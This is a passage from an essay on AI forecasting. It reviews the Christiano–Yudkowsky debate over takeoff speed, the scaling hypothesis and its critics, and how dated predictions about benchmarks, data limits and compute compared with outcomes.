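Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and that a trait that isn't being selected for can change quickly as a side effect of one that changes slowly. AI developers, however, try to make their systems as useful as possible. If general reasoning is valuable, they should find a weak form of it early and then improve it, so the AI equivalent of a chimpanzee would already be doing useful work.

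Yudkowsky answers that evolution was not selecting humans for engineering either. It favoured brains good at making handaxes and outwitting rivals, and those brains could also build nuclear plants. He takes this as evidence about intelligence itself, because small changes that open up many abilities at once must exist whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's explanation gives a reason AI might be different but doesn't establish that it will be.

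I think a commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* identifies the real disagreement, which is whether AI researchers would overlook a simple but powerful change for a long time. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture probably did exist. If researchers find such a change for AI early, they will first use it in a weak system and its benefits will grow gradually. If they miss it for years while compute keeps growing, the first system to include it could be far ahead of everything else. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, AI researcher Richard Ngo evaluated Christiano's reply, found the arguments speculative, and moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

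*Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* frames the disagreement as whether most progress will come from existing kinds of systems getting better or from new kinds that improve more steeply. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the best AI example of the second. Gundlach's team estimated that the switch was equivalent to about three years of growth in compute, which is large enough to surprise forecasters but tiny compared with the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

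Events since 2021 have partly favoured each side. Christiano predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that they would greatly speed up programming well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Coding agents have developed roughly this way. Christiano also expected AI revenue and research spending to reach trillions of dollars before AI became that powerful, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $105 billion in combined annualized revenue by August 2026, which is well short of trillions but a move towards what Christiano expected.

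Yudkowsky did better on mathematics. In early 2022 Christiano gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. But with forecasts of 8% and 16%, this result favours Yudkowsky by only two to one. Christiano had also thought an AI even less likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, and the systems did not solve it that year.

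### What text prediction might teach

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about AI in general, but the essayist Gwern Branwen focused on pretraining in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020). Branwen argued that once researchers have a network design that scales well, training ever larger versions on enough data should produce increasingly sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour becomes the easiest way to keep lowering the loss.

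A model can learn spelling and grammar first because they help with almost every sentence. Later improvements depend on rarer and more difficult patterns. In a novel, for example, remembering that a character has died might help predict only a few words in each chapter, but getting those words right requires following the plot. The last small reductions in loss may therefore require the most understanding. This would explain how steady scaling could produce surprising new abilities, but it doesn't let us predict which abilities will appear or when.

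According to Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, many researchers first dismissed GPT-3 as a very expensive way to get moderately better scores, but half a year later said they had predicted it all along. Such shifts are a good reason to score only forecasts that people wrote down beforehand.

"More Is Different for AI" (2022), an essay series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, argued that increases in scale often cause qualitative changes. A small amount of uranium is harmless, but enough of it in one place sustains a chain reaction. Steinhardt therefore expected future AI systems to behave in unfamiliar ways, but also thought that experiments on current systems could teach researchers a lot about future ones. In 2023 Steinhardt predicted that language models would probably be superhuman at some tasks by 2030, including coding, hacking and mathematics. The wave of problems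 solved in 2026 suggests that the prediction about mathematics was not too bold.

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have long argued that text prediction cannot lead to general intelligence. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, says that people learn much of what they know about the world by seeing and acting, and that text leaves out most of that knowledge. He also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes, as they do on a strictly scored task with many steps. If each token has a 1% chance of making an answer irretrievably wrong, a 500-token answer will be right less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often can.

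Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects that scaling laws are observed patterns that could stop holding, and that a model can predict text well without a reliable understanding of the world. In September 2025, after GPT-5 disappointed many users, he wrote in The New York Times that scaling alone would not lead to general intelligence, and called for research into other approaches. LeCun left Meta a few months later to start a company developing AI that learns how the physical world works.

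Someone can think text prediction is insufficient and still expect AI to keep progressing. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning and longer reasoning helped o3 score 18 points higher on the ECI. This supports the view that pretraining needed other methods to produce the strongest systems, and counts against the prediction that language models as a whole would soon stop improving. The systems that solved famous problems in 2026 also used much more than pretraining, so they don't show what text prediction could have achieved alone.

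### How past forecasts turned out

One of the most detailed early forecasts is Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). Finnveden plotted the scores of GPT-3's eight model sizes in 11 categories of tests against loss, then used the scaling laws of Kaplan's team to estimate how much compute would bring the loss, and therefore the scores, to a given level.

On average, the largest GPT-3 model's performance fit the trend from the smaller models, even though its arithmetic improved sharply. Finnveden estimated that scores close to the maximum would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, and more likely than not 100,000 to a million times as much. He expected better algorithms to reduce this, perhaps tenfold after allowing for problems such as a shortage of data. He would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough.

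GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3. It came close to the maximum on some tests, scoring about 95% on HellaSwag, which involves choosing sensible endings for short passages, and 96% on a set of school science questions. It scored 88% and 81% on two others. Finnveden's forecast had overestimated how much compute such scores would require, mainly because the early scaling laws underestimated the benefit of more training data. When he redrew the graph with Chinchilla's formula, GPT-4's average on these four tests matched the trend from earlier models. His assumption that scores would follow loss was much more accurate than the formula he had used to predict loss.

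The Chinchilla correction, which made high test scores seem closer, made brain-sized models seem further away in another forecast. In 2020 Cotra had estimated the compute needed for transformative AI partly by comparing a network's parameters with the connections in a human brain. Under Chinchilla's formula, a network of a given size needs more text, and therefore more compute, to train. Finnveden reran this part of Cotra's model with the new formula in the discussion under *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, and the median estimate of the compute needed rose about 300-fold.

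Finnveden also expected models with nearly perfect scores to remain much worse than people at many important tasks. This was true of GPT-4, which did very well on several of the tests but could not reliably carry out long projects. Later evidence supports his expectation that average scores would improve steadily. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a study of models of 36 different sizes, found a fairly smooth, S-shaped relationship between compute and overall performance.

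The next table compares other dated forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters recruited by Steinhardt, 2021: a best score of about 13% on MATH, a test of competition problems, by June 2022 | About 50% | Ability |
| LeCun, January 2022: no model trained purely on text would learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it | Chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 | Ability |
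| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022: developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 | Developers found ways to use more web pages and to reuse text | Date |
| Marcus, November 2024: scaling had reached diminishing returns | OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat through most of 2025, then fell quickly | Loss, after a year of looking right |
| Cotra, January 2026: a record time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year | By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative | Date |

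People remember these forecasts partly because the outcomes were striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often forecasters are wrong. But the forecasts were wrong in very different ways. The MATH forecast failed because Google trained a strong language model on more mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took its most common answer across many attempts. A perfect forecast of the original model's pretraining loss would not have been enough to predict the score.

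Forecasters also underestimate how readily developers work around obstacles, as Villalobos's team did when predicting a shortage of high-quality text. Sutskever's 2024 "peak data" argument allowed for such workarounds. But his claim that pretraining as people knew it would end has looked weaker since the training loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly in 2026, unless the company changed its methods considerably.

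The errors about loss also had different causes. Finnveden used the wrong formula for how loss falls with compute. People who extended OpenAI's flat record into 2026 could have been wrong even with a perfect formula, because they also needed to know when the company would make larger training runs work, which outside forecasters had little chance of knowing.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made one of his claims about the limits of AI easy to check by betting on it with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. They agreed on ten difficult tasks, including writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If not, he will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Marcus will give $2,000 if he loses.
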